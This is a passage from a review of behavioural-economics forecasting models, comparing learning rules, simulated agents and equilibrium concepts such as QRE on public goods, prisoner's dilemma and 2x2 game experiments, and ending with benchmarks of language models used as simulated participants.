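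The conversion works less well for players who give much less than their neighbours. If an agent gave 2 and its neighbours average 8, the original rule predicts 3.6 and φ would be 1.8, which is not a valid probability. The random version cannot make a player deliberately catch up with generous neighbours.

The divergence scores for the simulated distributions are as follows.

| Rule | Original version | Random version |
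|---|---|---|
| Two-factor | 2.42 | 0.59 |
| Discounted two-factor | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Threshold | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| Discounted threshold | 3.17 | 0.66 |
| Baseline that ignores the neighbours | – | 0.59 |
| EWA | – | 1.12 |

The baseline repeats the last contribution with a fixed probability, and otherwise gives a random amount or nothing. Only two of the four random rules outperform it, contrary to what Wunder and colleagues say. The two-factor version ties with it and the discounted threshold version does worse. Most of the improvement therefore comes from letting agents repeat their last contribution or jump to another amount, and only a little from how they respond to their neighbours.

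Both columns of the table use a separate rule for each player, so the table does not show that different rules are needed to reproduce the two peaks. Wunder and colleagues did not report how a population with one shared random rule would have scored. They drew the agents' first contributions from the real first rounds of the test games. A forecast for a game that nobody has played would have to predict those contributions, and in the prisoner's dilemma the first move accounted for a good part of the difficulty.

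The next-move test would have favoured the worse rule. Suppose the player in the example gives 10 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. A forecast of 7.5 has a typical error of 4.3 points. Drawing the forecast from the correct probabilities raises the typical error to 6.1, because the drawn move and the player's actual move vary independently. Wunder and colleagues found the same problem in their data and left this error measure out when they compared the random rules.

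A harder test used rules fitted only to the games without computer players. The discounted rule averaged 0.17 in other treatments, compared with 0.24 for the baseline and 0.77 for EWA. One of these treatments was run several months later with mostly different participants, who could also see what their neighbours' neighbours did. The discounted rule scored 0.08 there and the baseline 0.19.

### Networks that nobody has played on

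Suri and Watts found that the shape of the network made no significant difference to contributions, but their networks had only 24 players, so people were never many steps apart. Wunder and colleagues therefore used the discounted random rule to simulate networks of 24 to 2,400 agents in six shapes. Size had no effect in any of the six shapes.

The rule itself made a large effect of network size unlikely. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, each contribution enters the same number of neighbourhood averages with the same weight, so the neighbourhood averages have the same mean as the contributions. If all agents follow one two-factor rule, the group's average in the next round is then β₁ plus β₂ times its current average, whatever the network's size or shape. The network could still matter a little, because the simulated agents had different rules and those contributing zero no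 longer responded to their neighbours.

They next changed the number of neighbours in networks of 240 agents. Raising it for everyone had no effect, but giving some agents many neighbours and others few lowered contributions. Wunder and colleagues explain that players effectively split their contribution among their links, so a well-connected player gives little to each neighbour while receiving from many. Poorly connected players lose out and contribute less.

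Contributions partly recovered when well-connected agents were mostly linked to one another. They also recovered when the more generous agents had the most neighbours, and fell further when the least generous did. The last two simulations need agents that differ in generosity, so they cannot be run with a single rule for all agents.

Wunder and colleagues acknowledge that the finding about the number of neighbours assumes the same return from each contributed point however many neighbours share it. The assumption is implicit because the rule contains no payoffs. Suppose a player with five neighbours gets back 0.4 points for each point contributed. The six people who share it then receive 2.4 points in all. With 59 neighbours and the same return, each point would be worth 24 points to the sixty people who share it, and people might well give more. If the total stayed at 2.4, the return would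 fall to 0.04 and people might give less. Wunder and colleagues write that "we cannot say" how players would behave in that case, because the model does not represent how a player evaluates the game. They recommend treating the simulated results as hypotheses for new experiments.

### Identical agents that come to differ

In the prisoner's dilemma, differences between players seemed to matter much less. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried a version of their model with two types of agent, each with its own six parameters, plus one parameter for the types' shares. The mean squared error for average cooperation in new sessions fell only from 0.0138 to 0.0136, and the error for cooperation in each round of each supergame fell from 0.0309 to 0.0302. Adding a group of agents who always defect made the forecast of average cooperation slightly worse, with an error of 0.0143.

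They argue that much of the variety among participants comes from experience. For example, two agents with the same fitted parameters can diverge in the design with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, the most favourable to cooperation in the 2011 experiment. Each cooperates in the first round of its first supergame with probability 55%. One agent has five supergames of four rounds each in which both players always cooperate, and its probability of cooperating in the first round rises to 98%. The other happens to defect in the first round of each of its first five supergames, each time against a player who cooperates in that round and then defects for the rest of the supergame. It gains about 1.09 each time, and its probability of cooperating in the first round falls to 31%. An observer could easily mistake this difference for an innate one.

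Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder checked whether the usual method of sorting people into types would lead to this mistake. In that method, researchers list fixed strategies, allow for errors in carrying them out, and estimate the share of participants who use each. They applied it to the last third of each session, both for 1,312 people who had played the six designs and for simulated agents that all had the same parameters. The table shows the percentages for three designs.

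| Delta-RD | Who played | Always defect | Defect first, then copy | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | People | 70 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Identical agents | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | People | 41 | 11 | 15 | 27 | 7 |
| | Identical agents | 30 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.36 | People | 12 | 3 | 33 | 36 | 16 |
| | Identical agents | 7 | 8 | 32 | 30 | 22 |

The method finds about as much variety among the identical agents as among people, so finding several strategies in the data is not evidence that participants arrived with different rules. However, in five of the six designs there are fewer constant defectors among the agents than among people, which suggests that some participants would have defected whatever happened to them. Real sessions also varied more than simulated ones, perhaps because the mix of participants differed from session to session.

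Allowing for differences between players helped more when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted individual moves. They assumed up to three types of player and used each person's choices so far to judge their likely type. The table gives the average negative logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to people's actual choices, so lower is better.

| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
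|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one rule without learning | 0.389 | 0.315 | 0.298 |
| Six-parameter learning model | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.288 |

Going from one player type to three improves the score by 0.091 in models without learning and by 0.033 in models with it. So learning accounts for roughly two thirds of what looked like differences between types. Boosted trees reached 0.225, so some individual differences remained.

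Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that types might help more if researchers knew something about the participants in each session. They cite an experiment in which groups of more intelligent people cooperated more.

### What pooling does to the choice of rule

A single rule fitted to many people's choices can forecast the average well and still be the wrong kind of rule. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that when players' parameters differ, pooled estimation can strongly favour reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias affects both comparisons of how well the two kinds of model fit and estimates of how much each contributes to a combined model such as EWA.

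Such a bias can arise even when nobody reacts to anything. Suppose half of all players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so in the pooled data people cooperate 68% of the time after cooperating and 32% after defecting. A rule that uses a player's own past choices, as reinforcement learning does, will fit this difference as a response to the past. A belief model mainly uses the partner's past choices, which in this example reveal nothing about the player.

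Agents fitted to the pooled data would cooperate half of the time on average, as people do. But over ten rounds, 48% of the agents would cooperate four, five or six times, compared with 12% of the people, most of whom cooperate either often or rarely. Because the averages match, the mistake would show up in a count of how many players cooperated how often, rather than in a forecast of average cooperation.

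Researchers can estimate how the parameters are distributed across players instead of estimating a single value for everyone. Wilcox found that this greatly reduces the bias, even if they assume the wrong kind of distribution. Nyarko and Schotter had avoided the problem by fitting each person separately, and belief learning did better than reinforcement learning for most of their students. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of the theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cite Wilcox's result as a reason for leaving out most of the work that fits learning models to experiments.

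Differences between players also make it harder to tell models apart. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's check on artificial data, the correct model's lead was significant in 99.9% of resamples when all agents were identical, but in only 70.7% when each had different parameters.

Players who learn in the same way can also start with different expectations. In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2022) asked participants which strategies they thought others would choose. Participants' beliefs differed, strongly predicted whether they cooperated, and changed with experience. Most participants chose strategies that did well given their beliefs. The six-parameter model cannot represent these initial differences because it gives every player in a given design the same probability of cooperating at the start.

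### When a few stubborn players matter

Differences in expectations may matter most in games with a known last round, where cooperation should unravel from the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that experienced participants tend to use threshold strategies, cooperating as long as their partner does until a round in which they plan to defect regardless. With experience, the first defection comes earlier. Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each participant and simulated play with these estimates to study long-run play and what slows the unravelling.

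A ten-round game with the textbook payoffs shows how a mixture of players can slow it. The example assumes that once one player defects, both defect for the rest of the game.

| Planned first defection | Earnings if the partner plans round 9 | Earnings if the partner plans round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 8 | 28 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 25 | 28 |

If everyone plans to defect in round 10, the best reply is to start defecting in round 9. If everyone then does that, the best reply is to start in round 8, and so on towards the first round. But if more than half of the players cooperate until round 10, starting in round 9 earns more than starting any earlier. A simulation that replaces a mixture of stubborn and quick learners with one average learner could therefore get the speed at which cooperation declines wrong.

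### Why the two games gave different answers

Part of the disagreement between the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma comes from the number of actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, the average determines the distribution of choices in a round, so average cooperation of 40% means that 40% of players cooperated. In a public goods game with contributions from 0 to 10, an average of 4 could mean that everyone gave 4, or that 40% gave 10 and the rest gave nothing. So a model can match the average in a single round and still get the distribution wrong in the public goods game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

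In the six-parameter model, prisoner's dilemma participants behave differently partly because they had different experiences over many supergames. The rules of Wunder and colleagues don't learn, so if a player gave little because earlier neighbours had been selfish, the fitted parameters make this a lasting trait. Some of the nine common types may therefore be the result of experience.

The two studies had similar amounts of data per person, and the main difference was in how the researchers could use it. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder had about 89 choices per participant. In the 73 games of Wunder and colleagues, somewhat more than 150 participants filled 1,552 places, so each played about ten games, or some 90 rounds after the opening ones. Because participants returned, the test games included many people whose rules the researchers had already estimated, and the improvement from 2.18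 to 1.83 in these games came from knowing who was playing. The prisoner's dilemma test sessions contained new participants, so a second type could improve the forecast only through its share of the population.

One learning rule is therefore probably enough to forecast average cooperation among new participants in a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence for giving people different rules is stronger when the aim is to forecast how earnings are distributed, what a particular person will do, or what happens when generous people occupy certain positions. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to fit a shared rule and a mixture of rules to the same games and compare how well each predicts the full distribution of behaviour among people who were in neither sample.

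### Comparing whole societies

*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026) came closer to such a comparison. It uses the Junior High Game, which is more complicated than either of the other two games. Each player tries to become popular. In every round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. Gifts raise the receiver's popularity. Attacks lower the victim's popularity and raise the attacker's, unless the victim has kept enough tokens to block them. Tokens have more effect when a popular player uses them. Players form alliances, punish people and gang up on rivals.

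Skaggs and Crandall had records of 66 games with 5 to 12 players, and set aside 15 games between people for testing. They used two kinds of rule. The first has seven parameters and adapts tit-for-tat, so an agent returns what other players did in the previous round. The second has thirty parameters, and an agent following it sorts players into groups, chooses a group to support and defends it against outsiders.

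They also fitted each rule in two ways. The first searched for the single set of parameters that best matched everyone's choices. The second evolved a pool of 100 sets, so that every recorded player had at least one set that described their play about as well as any other. They then simulated whole games with agents who either shared the single set or drew their own from the pool, and compared the results with the test games on eleven measures, including inequality, the share of tokens used for attacks and how far players split into camps. The table gives a summary distance that accounts for the variation in each measure and the correlations between them.

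| Agents | Distance from human games |
|---|---|
| Group-based rule, pool of players | 3.39 |
| Group-based rule, not fitted to people | 7.09 |
| Tit-for-tat rule, pool of players | 7.66 |
| Group-based rule, average player | 9.22 |
| Tit-for-tat rule, average player | 11.57 |
| Random moves in human proportions | 18.82 |

For both rules, agents drawn from a pool resembled people much more closely than copies of the average player did. Copies of the average player gave away most of their tokens and rarely kept any or attacked, so their societies were richer and more equal than human ones. Group-based agents fitted to the average player were even further from people than agents whose parameters had evolved in simulations without any human data. But drawing agents from a pool did not make the tit-for-tat rule a good match for people, so the right mixture of players could not make up for an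 unsuitable rule.

Only the best agents were statistically indistinguishable from people. This is weak evidence of a match, because 15 games is a small sample for estimating how eleven measures vary together. These agents also changed their choices less from round to round than people do.

Skaggs and Crandall then had eight experienced players play eight games, each with four people and four of the best agents, and asked them to identify the agents. They labelled the other players correctly 56.7% of the time. Skaggs and Crandall give chance as 57.1%, but that is the score for calling everyone an agent. Someone who labelled four of the other seven players as agents at random would be right 51% of the time. Over 224 guesses, the difference between 51% and 56.7% could be luck, so people could at best barely tell the agents from other people.

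The agents still behaved differently from the people in these games, using 5% of their tokens for attacks while the people used 15%. These eight people were also more aggressive than the players in the earlier records. The agents kept playing much as before because their pool contained only the kinds of player that Skaggs and Crandall had recorded.

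## Equilibrium models compared with simulated agents

Game theorists have long forecast games that nobody has played by solving them for an equilibrium. The equilibrium gives the share of choices that goes to each action once no player has a reason to change. It does not describe how play reaches that point or what individual players do. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, do not assume that people play in this stationary way. They expect each person to learn differently, and ask only whether the resulting averages lie close to the equilibrium.

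### One game solved two ways

The first of their twelve games has the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

This is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player wants to play Up against Left and Down against Right, while the column player wants to play Right against Up and Left against Down, so one of them would always rather have chosen differently. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize.

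If the column player chooses Left with probability *q*, the row player earns 10*q* on average from Up and 10 − *q* from Down. The row player is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 10/11, or about 91%. Similarly, the column player is willing to randomize only if the row player chooses Up with probability *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. Each player's equilibrium mixture therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs.

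Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. Its players choose better actions more often but make errors, and everyone's beliefs allow for those errors. The usual version is

P(Up) = exp(λ*E*(Up)) / (exp(λ*E*(Up)) + exp(λ*E*(Down))),

with a matching equation for Left and Right. *E* is the expected payoff against the other player's actual, error-prone mixture, and λ sets how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows the solution of this game approaches the Nash equilibrium. The formula looks like the last step of EWA, with expected payoffs in place of attractions. In this game the two equations become

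*p* = 1/(1 + exp(λ(10 − 11*q*)))

*q* = 1/(1 + exp(λ(11*p* − 1)))

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) gives λ = 1.05 as the best single value for all twelve games. The solution is then *p* = 4.2% and *q* = 63.8%, and these two probabilities are consistent with each other. If the column player chooses Left 63.8% of the time, Down earns the row player 9.36 and Up earns 6.38. Because this gap is large, the row player chooses Up only 4.2% of the time. Left then earns the column player 8.96 and Right earns 8.42. Because this gap is small, the column player often errs by choosing Right, and chooses Left only 63.8% of the time.

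In the experiment, people chose Up 7.9% of the time and Left 69.0%. The Nash equilibrium predicts Up almost exactly but is off by 22 percentage points for Left, while QRE is off by 4 points for Up and 5 for Left.

### Other resting points, and models of a first encounter

Selten and Chmura tested three more stationary concepts, as they call models that forecast a resting distribution.

- In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a few past moves by opponents and picks the best reply to that sample. With a sample of 12, the row player in the game above chooses Up only if at least 11 of the remembered moves were Left. The equilibrium is about 9% Up and 70% Left.
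- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls an equal number of past payoffs from each action and picks the action with the higher total.
- In impulse-balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more with the other action feels an impulse towards it, in proportion to the difference. Payoffs below the amount the player could have guaranteed count double. Play comes to rest where the expected impulses in both directions are equal, here at 7% Up and 58% Left. This concept has no parameter to estimate.

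Level-k models instead describe how people reason about a game they meet for the first time. They extend the level-1 model, in which players choose the best reply to an opponent who picks at random (level 0). A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the game above, a level-1 row player chooses Down and a level-1 column player chooses Right. A level-2 column player expects the row player to choose Down, and so chooses Left. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players choose the best reply to a mixture of all lower levels.

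Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared how well such models and QRE predicted withheld data from ten data sets of two-player games. The most accurate of the established models was quantal level-k, which combines a few steps of reasoning with errors like those in QRE. A variant with fewer parameters was even more accurate. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the fitted average number of steps was between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the 1.5 its inventors recommended.

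Level-k models could supply the opening moves that are hard to forecast with simulators. In their standard form they do not help with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because every player above level 0 defects in a single round. To help, they would have to model players as reasoning about strategies for the whole repeated game.

### Equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma usually has many equilibria, so a forecast requires a rule for choosing among them. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report average cooperation on either side of the two thresholds derived in the first section. The last two columns of the table show the forecasts from two such rules.

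| Type of design | Sessions | Actual cooperation | Most cooperative equilibrium | Cooperation only if risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 20 | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| It can be, but is not risk-dominant | 28 | 18.6% | 100% | 0% |
| It is risk-dominant | 113 | 53.6% | 100% | 100% |

The figures support the theory's account of incentives. Cooperation is rare where no equilibrium supports it, only slightly more common where one does but cooperating with a stranger is too risky, and far more common above the second threshold. These differences grow with experience. Cooperation in opening rounds tends to rise over a session when Delta-RD is above 0.15 and to fall when Delta-RD is negative, as expected if learning leads players toward equilibrium.

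Both rules, though, forecast actual cooperation rates poorly. The first is off by about 48 percentage points on average and the second by about 37, whereas a constant forecast had a typical error of 23 points on the same sessions. Neither rule explains why some people cooperate where it cannot be profitable, why almost half of all choices above the second threshold are defections, or why sessions of the same design differ so much.

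QRE is a stronger candidate, but it has to be applied to the right game. In a single round it gives the same low cooperation rate for every continuation probability. Suppose instead that players choose between two strategies for the whole supergame, Grim and constant defection. If a share *x* of players choose Grim, then in rescaled payoffs Grim's advantage over defection is

*x*(1/(1 − δ) − 1 − *g*) − (1 − *x*)*l*,

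and the equilibrium is the value of *x* that solves *x* = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × advantage)). The table applies this with λ = 1, a round number not fitted to anything, to three designs of the 2011 experiment. The last column gives the estimated share of experienced people whose strategy opened with defection, from the strategy estimates in the previous section.

| R | δ | Delta-RD | Defectors in QRE | People who opened by defecting |
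|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.32 | 86% | 96% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 43% | 52% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 6% | 15% |

That is close for a model with one unfitted parameter, but three designs are weak evidence. The design with *g* = *l* = 2 and δ = 0.8, where Delta-RD is zero, is a harder case. At λ = 1, half of the players choose Grim. At λ = 2 there are three equilibria, with 2%, 50% and 98% choosing Grim, and the model does not determine which one occurs. The usual convention is to start from the single solution at λ = 0 and follow it as λ increases. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that this convention leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this type, so it brings back the second threshold. In this design the solution stays at 50%, but a population that adjusted its play step by step from slightly above or below 50% would drift towards one of the other two equilibria. A simulation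 can show how often each outcome occurs.

### Twelve games in Bonn

The most thorough comparison of equilibrium models is Selten and Chmura's. Each of their games has two players, two actions per player and a single equilibrium, in which both players randomize, so the models don't have to choose among equilibria. They recruited 864 students in Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, each with four row players and four column players. Everyone played one game for 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents from their group, and learned the opponent's choice after each round.

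Selten and Chmura measured the squared distance between each model's predictions and every group's frequencies of Up and Left. They allowed each model at most one parameter, with the same value for all twelve games. Earlier studies had fitted QRE's parameter λ to each game separately, and they object that a parameter fitted this way "does half the job" when there are only two numbers to predict. They ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash, with QRE barely ahead of Nash.

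Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected errors in the original calculations and found that Nash clearly fits worst while the other four models do about equally well. QRE's poor fit had come largely from one wrong estimate, a λ of 8.84, which gives 7% Up and 88% Left in the first game, almost the same as Nash. The corrected λ of 1.05 moves Left to 64%, close to the observed 69%.

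Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts tied. In their new tests over all the games, payoff sampling was significantly better than QRE, action sampling was better only at the 10% significance level, and impulse balance did not differ significantly from QRE.

Brunner and colleagues also argued that impulse balance owes much of its success to counting losses double. When they added loss aversion to the other three models and applied them to data from earlier experiments, all three outperformed impulse balance. Selten and colleagues answered that this held for one game from an earlier study. In the twelve Bonn games, loss aversion made both sampling models worse and left QRE about the same overall.

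Their reply points to a more serious problem for forecasting new designs. Across the data sets that Brunner and colleagues analysed, the best-fitting λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 and the best-fitting sample size for action sampling from 1 to 12. Some of these estimates come from only a few groups, so part of the variation is probably noise. But a one-parameter model can forecast a new game only if the parameter value estimated from earlier games also fits the new one.

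### Learning rules on the same games

Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, then let simulated agents play the twelve games. They copied the experiment, with eight agents per group, 200 rounds and random matching, and ran 500 groups for each learning rule in each game. Two of the rules, reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA, were familiar. The other two, action sampling and impulse matching, were learning versions of equilibrium models. An action-sampling agent draws 12 of its opponents' earlier moves and plays the best reply to them. An impulse-matching agent adds up the impulses towards each action and chooses actions in proportion to the sums.

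In the first game, a row agent of the second kind receives an impulse of 0.5 towards Up when the opponent plays Left, and of 9.5 towards Down when the opponent plays Right. If opponents play Left 58% of the time, the agent will choose Up with probability

0.58 × 0.5 / (0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 9.5) = 6.8%,

which is also the impulse-balance equilibrium.

Chmura and colleagues conclude that both new rules forecast average play better than every equilibrium model, but their comparison seems to favour the agents. They took the equilibrium models' distances from the earlier papers, which measured them against each group separately and so included the variation between groups. They compared the simulations with the average of all groups, which leaves that variation out. The table compares all the models with the average frequencies published for each game, using λ = 1.05 for QRE, and shows the typical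 difference between the forecast and observed shares of Up and Left.

| Forecast | Type | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | Equilibrium | 4 |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | Equilibrium | 4 |
| Impulse-matching learning | Simulated agents | 4 |
| Action-sampling learning | Simulated agents | 4 |
| QRE | Equilibrium | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | Equilibrium | 11 |
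| Reinforcement learning | Simulated agents | 15 |
| Self-tuning EWA | Simulated agents | 20 |
| Coin toss | – | 22 |

The two best learning rules forecast average play in these games as well as the equilibria they are based on, because their simulated agents settle almost exactly at those equilibria. Solving two equations gives nearly the same forecasts faster than simulating the agents. The other two rules forecast worse than Nash equilibrium.

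Self-tuning EWA predicts choices hardly better than a coin toss because its agents chose both actions about equally often in nearly every game. In the first game they chose Up half of the time, although Down would have earned almost twice as much against an opponent who also chose each action half of the time. Fitting λ separately to each game barely helped. Chmura and colleagues suspect that the agents keep adjusting to one another's inaccurate play, which makes their own play inaccurate too.

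Self-tuning EWA had the worst simulated averages of the four rules but was the best at predicting a person's next move. Chmura and colleagues scored each forecast on a scale from −1, for certainty in the wrong action, to 1, for certainty in the right one. Self-tuning EWA scored 0.637, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching beat a fixed forecast that used the game's real average frequencies. Chmura and colleagues had to estimate λ separately for the two tests and got 0.436 for next moves and 0.278 for simulations.

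An equilibrium model has the opposite weakness. It predicts a fixed distribution of choices, so it ignores what a particular opponent has been doing. Kolumbus and Noti asked how much a player would earn by always choosing the best reply to a model's forecast of the opponent's next move. Using the true average frequencies as the forecast would earn 78% of the maximum, the most any fixed distribution can achieve, compared with 87.5% for their best neural network.

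### When one player teaches the others

In all these games, players meet random opponents and have little reason to influence anyone's future behaviour. Chong, Camerer and Ho studied games in which players do have that incentive. In a trust game, for example, a borrower faces a series of lenders who don't know whether the borrower is honest. A borrower who would like to default may repay early loans so that later lenders will still lend. Similarly, in entry games, an established firm may fight early challengers to deter later ones.

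Equilibrium models do forecast how behaviour changes within a supergame here, because their players know how many rounds remain and how much a reputation is still worth. But they leave out any change in behaviour from one supergame to the next. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2006) adds learning. Some of its short-run players, such as the lenders, follow self-tuning EWA. Some of its long-run players, such as the borrower, foresee how the others will learn and "teach" them by choosing actions that earn the long-run players more later.

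This model fitted data from 28 sessions much better than standard equilibrium models did, but its margin over QRE is less clear. An earlier working paper, *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), tested a similar model on 28 sessions with about 25,000 observations and found it fitted only modestly better than its QRE benchmark. The published model also contains a version of QRE as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse than that version. Both results concern how well the models fit recorded choices, not how well they simulate whole games.

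### What each kind of model can offer

A researcher who needs the average result of a game with a single equilibrium has good reasons to use an equilibrium model. It has one parameter or none, so it can hardly overfit. It can forecast the result under new payoffs without new data. The forecast can be calculated exactly, while a simulation has to be run many times. Selten and Chmura add that building a learning model involves many small decisions, any of which may affect the outcome. Equilibrium conditions also let a theorist derive how behaviour will respond to a change in the game.

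The equations can also be used in reverse, to estimate a game's payoffs from how people played it. Noti did this for the twelve games, hiding one payoff at a time. In the first game, the row player gets 10 points for Up and Left. If that payoff is hidden, the observed frequencies give an estimate of 10.1 with the QRE formula and 13.5 with the Nash condition. Over all the games, the four behavioural models came closer to the hidden payoffs than Nash did, although they made some large errors. The comparison slightly favours QRE, because λ is estimated from the same data.

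Equilibrium models can also miss payoff changes that affect how people play. Selten and Chmura made six of their games by adding a constant to some payoffs in the other six, without changing any payoff difference between a player's two actions. Nash, QRE and action sampling therefore give the same forecast for both games in a pair. But people chose Left 69% of the time in the first game and 56% in its twin, and they chose Up 8% of the time in the first game and 14% in its twin.

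Simulated agents can be used to predict how cooperation develops over a session, what happens if the session is twice as long, and how much sessions of the same design will differ, none of which an equilibrium model addresses. How useful this is depends on the game. In the Bonn experiment, a group's frequencies typically differed from the average for its game by only about 5 percentage points, so one number per action describes the results well. Sessions of the same prisoner's dilemma typically differed from their average by 14 points, so a single equilibrium prediction would describe the results poorly even if it were correct on average.

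### The contest that nobody has run

A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same training data, test them on the same held-out designs and score them on the same target. None of the comparisons above does all of this. Chmura and colleagues estimated their parameters on the same twelve games they used for the comparison. Kolumbus and Noti held out whole games and included equilibrium models, but they tested next-move prediction. Wright and Leyton-Brown used withheld data, but their games were played once and they left out learning models. Nay and Vorobeychik simulated agents in held-out designs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as did Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, but neither pair included QRE among the models they compared, so there is apparently no fair comparison for that game.

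Comparing the two-strategy QRE with the learning agents would take little work because the data already exist. A researcher could estimate λ for the QRE on four of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's five ranges of designs, forecast average cooperation in the fifth, and compare the errors with the agents' errors. The researcher would have to fix the rule for choosing among several equilibria in advance.

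New experiments should then concentrate on designs where the forecasts differ. Varying session length would separate QRE from the learning agents better than varying *g* and *l* at the same Delta-RD. QRE forecasts the same cooperation rate after five supergames as after fifty, while the agents' forecast changes in most designs. Pairs with the same Delta-RD but different *g* and *l* are useful against a regression on Delta-RD, but they would hardly separate QRE from the agents, because both respond to *g* in the same directions. For example, with *g* + *l* = 2 and δ = 0.75, QRE at λ = 1 forecasts 73% Grim players when *g* is 1.4 and 87% when *g* is 0.6. With δ = 0.5 the order reverses, to 37% and 30%.

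## Language models as the decision rule

Every decision rule described so far works on a fixed list of inputs. Nay and Vorobeychik's regressions had a variable for random payoffs, while fEWA had none for the continuation probability. To simulate a game with a new feature, a researcher has to add a variable to the rule and find data to fit it. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, makes this step unnecessary because the researcher can describe the game in words and ask the model for a move.

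In each round of a repeated game, software writes a prompt for each agent with the rules, the payoffs and whatever that agent could have seen so far. The model returns a move, the software calculates everyone's earnings, and the next prompts include the results. The prompt therefore supplies the inputs to the decision rule, and the network determines its functional form. A setting called temperature controls how random the moves are. Near 0, the same prompt almost always produces the same move.

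Such agents can also use features of a game that a formula has no term for. In a public goods game with chat, for instance, they could at least discuss a plan like that of the 15 players who spent all their coins on rewarding one another.

The drawback of language models is that nobody fitted them to behave like participants. Their behaviour comes mostly from text, such as novels, textbooks and reports of experiments, and from further training to be helpful assistants. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives an example from the 11–20 money-request game, in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran this game with 108 students, 32% asked for 17 and 30% for 18. Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play it 1,000 times at a temperature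 of 1, and it asked for 19 in 87% of them.

### What the models do without human data

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes SILICA, a set of five simulated experiments with known human results, built by Raad Bin Tareaf. He tested twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a ten-round public goods game, people start by giving about half of their endowment and end at about 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough runs came within ten percentage points of the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, three gave exactly the same amount, and one gave less. Agents following a simple conditional-cooperation rule in the same software reduced their contributions from 48% to 7%.

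In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, human studies report average cooperation between 20% and 50%. Ten of the twelve language models cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%. A reinforcement learner cooperated 42% of the time. The language models were therefore worse than simple one-line rules at reproducing how play develops.

The models also responded to details that should not matter. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. A simulation that uses such a model could therefore show an effect of the experimental design that comes only from the wording of the prompt. However, only 8 of 71 comparisons that changed the presentation but not the information gave a significant difference.

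Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also found no decline in simulated contributions across six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Human contributions fell over ten rounds, while simulated ones stayed flat or rose at every size. The agents gave more when the prompt described a game that might go on indefinitely than one with a fixed number of rounds. But they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game without working out what its rules imply.

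Both benchmarks used small open models, so their failures may not carry over to the strongest current ones. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested ten models, including commercial ones, on 12 published studies of judgment, social behaviour and games. They scored how likely it was that the simulated and human data supported the same conclusion about each effect. Averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and how the prompt described the participants. In the simplest version of the score, agents whose data favoured neither conclusion would get 0.5. Giving each agent a backstory raised one model's score from 0.36 to 0.47 and lowered another's from 0.44 to 0.39.

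### A good average from the wrong players

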